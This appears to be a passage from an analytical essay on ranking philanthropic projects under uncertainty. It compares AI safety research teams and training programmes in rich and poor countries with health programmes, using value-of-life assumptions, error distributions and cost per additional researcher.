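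With base-10 logarithms, s is 0.61 when k is 10. The error in the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of 0.61 × √2, or 0.86. A tenfold advantage is 1 on this scale, or 1.16 standard deviations, which corresponds to a probability of 88 percent under a normal distribution. If k is 100, the advantage is only 0.58 standard deviations and the probability falls to 72 percent.

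| Advantage from the value of life | Each estimate within a factor of 3 | Within 10 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 83% | 68% | 59% |
| 10 times | 99% | 88% | 72% |
| 100 times | over 99% | 99% | 88% |

If both countries had the same VSL, each project would be equally likely to be the better one. The VSL therefore still matters a great deal when each estimate could be off by a factor of ten, and somewhat when it could be off by a factor of 100. These probabilities assume that the VSL should scale with income. A donor who rejects that assumption has no reason to prefer the richer country's project, however precise the estimates are.

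Uncertainty can make the VSL more important to a ranking. A project that looks unusually good probably does so partly because its estimate is too high by chance, so the project with the highest estimate in a long list tends to do worse than expected. This is called the optimizer's curse. Critics have urged GiveWell to model uncertainty explicitly, partly to avoid this problem. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell replies that its sceptical adjustments to the main inputs already deal with most of the problem, though not consistently, and promises more routine sensitivity checks.

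A simple correction pulls each estimate towards the value for a typical project. If 90 percent of projects are truly within a factor of ten of the typical one, and the estimates have errors of the same size, a project that looks ten times as effective as the typical one is probably about 3.2 times as effective. If the estimates could be off by a factor of 100, that project is probably only 1.6 times as effective.

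Correcting for errors in the effectiveness estimates shrinks a project's apparent advantage in effectiveness but not its advantage from a higher VSL, which comes from the elasticity the analyst chose. Suppose a project in a poor country looks ten times as effective as a typical one in a country with five times the income. At an elasticity of 1, the richer country's VSL is five times as high, so the poor country's project leads by 10 to 5 on the raw estimates. Correcting for errors of a factor of ten reduces the 10 to 3.2, which puts the richer country's project ahead. The weaker the evidence about effects, the more the ranking depends on the analyst's assumption about the value of life.

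Under a lognormal distribution, the average is higher than the median. It is 2.7 times the median if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten, and about 50 times if it could be off by a factor of 100. In the second case, the top 2.5 percent of possibilities account for 80 percent of the average. A funder who ranks projects by their average effect will therefore favour the least understood ones, unless it discounts the extremes as Rethink Priorities' sceptical setting does. The funder should also check whether a "best estimate" is a median or an average before comparing it with other estimates.

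### Errors that projects share

The calculation treated the two estimates' errors as independent, but two alignment teams share many of theirs. Both depend on how large the risk from AI is, whether alignment research can reduce it, and whether developers will adopt the results. If these shared assumptions make both estimates 50 times too high, the ratio between the teams is still correct:

(50 × effect of team A) ÷ (50 × effect of team B) = effect of team A ÷ effect of team B

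Only errors specific to each team can change how the teams rank. Suppose each team's estimated effect could be off by a factor of 100, but most of that uncertainty comes from shared assumptions and the team-specific part is only a factor of ten. A team with a tenfold estimated advantage over another is then the better one 88 percent of the time, the same as if there were no shared uncertainty. Since the VSL cancels out between such teams, the advantage would have to come from cost or quality.

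Shared errors don't cancel when a funder tests a project against a fixed bar, or compares an alignment team with a hospital programme that doesn't depend on the same assumptions. Suppose the estimate for the $10 million hospital programme in a low-income country could be off by a factor of three, and the estimate for the poor-country research team from the previous section by a factor of 100. Even with errors this large, the choice of VSL changes the odds considerably. The hospital programme has a 53 percent chance of being better with a common VSL, but a 19 percent chance with an elasticity of 1.

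### What differs between locations

A research team's location affects several steps in the chain, and its effect on price is the easiest to measure. The $500,000 that the Center for AI Safety allowed for one top scientist would pay for 24 places on the Cape Town fellowship, at about $20,500 each. The Center also allowed $50,000 a year for a doctoral student. If a university in Kenya or India could support an equally promising student for $10,000, $1 million would buy about 174 research years instead of 35, slightly more than it would buy with the top scientist.

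That comparison holds only if the student ends up doing equally useful work. A project that needs a lot of computing power also saves less by moving, and access to unreleased models is uneven, as it was with Mythos. A team far from the companies that build advanced AI may also find it harder to get its results adopted. The poor-country team from the first section costs 40 percent as much as the rich-country one, so it ranks first unless its research is less than 40 percent as likely to be useful and adopted.

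Teams far from the leading developers can have advantages. A team in India is probably better placed than one in London to influence Indian regulators, and researchers in Kenya are more likely to notice when a chatbot's safeguards fail in Swahili. The Center's models assigned no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so they would leave out much of this benefit.

To compare training programmes, a funder needs to know how many additional researchers each one produces. If a rich-country programme cost $60,000 per place and 20 percent of its graduates became safety researchers, but 15 percent would have done so anyway, it would produce five additional researchers per 100 places, at $1.2 million each. If 8 percent of graduates from a programme at Cape Town's price became safety researchers, and 1 percent would have done so anyway, it would produce seven, at about $290,000 each. The second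 programme would be about four times as cost-effective despite its lower success rate.

As well as in Cape Town, people train for safety research in Nairobi, at the ILINA Program, and in Buenos Aires, through the AI Safety Argentina scholarships. Impact Academy has recruited fellows from India. None of these programmes appears to have published how many participants were still doing safety research several years later, compared with similar people who didn't take part, so for now the claim that training is more cost-effective in these countries is based on prices.

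Even good data on graduates would not make every programme comparable. Holton notes that many participants in AI Safety Camp, an early-stage programme, go on to MATS, a more advanced one. The two programmes' costs per researcher can't be compared, because each depends on the other for its results. He also thinks a shortage of good research leads is the main limit on the size of the AI safety field. If so, a cheap fellowship in a city with no experienced mentors might add much less than paying a senior researcher to move there.

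### Weak estimates or unstated ones

Some people conclude that such estimates are too weak to rank projects. The Center's thousandfold uncertainty about useful topics and the unstable averages in Rethink Priorities' 2023 model are good evidence for this view. People can also be less willing to question a number that looks precise. Rethink Priorities concedes that a probability distribution may only replace ignorance with an arbitrary range.

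Supporters of explicit estimates answer that a funder who refuses to estimate still has to choose. Davis, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, says in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that people often decide between causes by intuition or rough allocation. He has an interest in explicit estimates, but AI safety grantmaking supports his claim. According to *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, evaluators usually rely on expert judgement, which implies an unstated threshold for funding, and the Long-Term Future Fund tended to spend around an hour on each grant.

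Written assumptions are easier to correct than a grantmaker's hunch. A reader of the Center's models can change the 20 percent discount rate and see how the results for student programmes change. The models' rankings may still be wrong, and an experienced grantmaker may know things about a team that no model includes. *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, a review by Dickens that Rethink Priorities commissioned, takes a less numerical approach. It surveys 34 areas of work and 77 organisations to find promising work that others neglect.

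Explicit estimates are most useful when the options being compared share the same errors or their estimates are far apart. They can reasonably rank two similar training programmes whose costs differ by a factor of five, provided somebody has followed up the graduates. If the estimates for an alignment team and a hospital programme differ by a factor of two, the ranking is unreliable, and a funder could fund some of each or pay for better evidence first.
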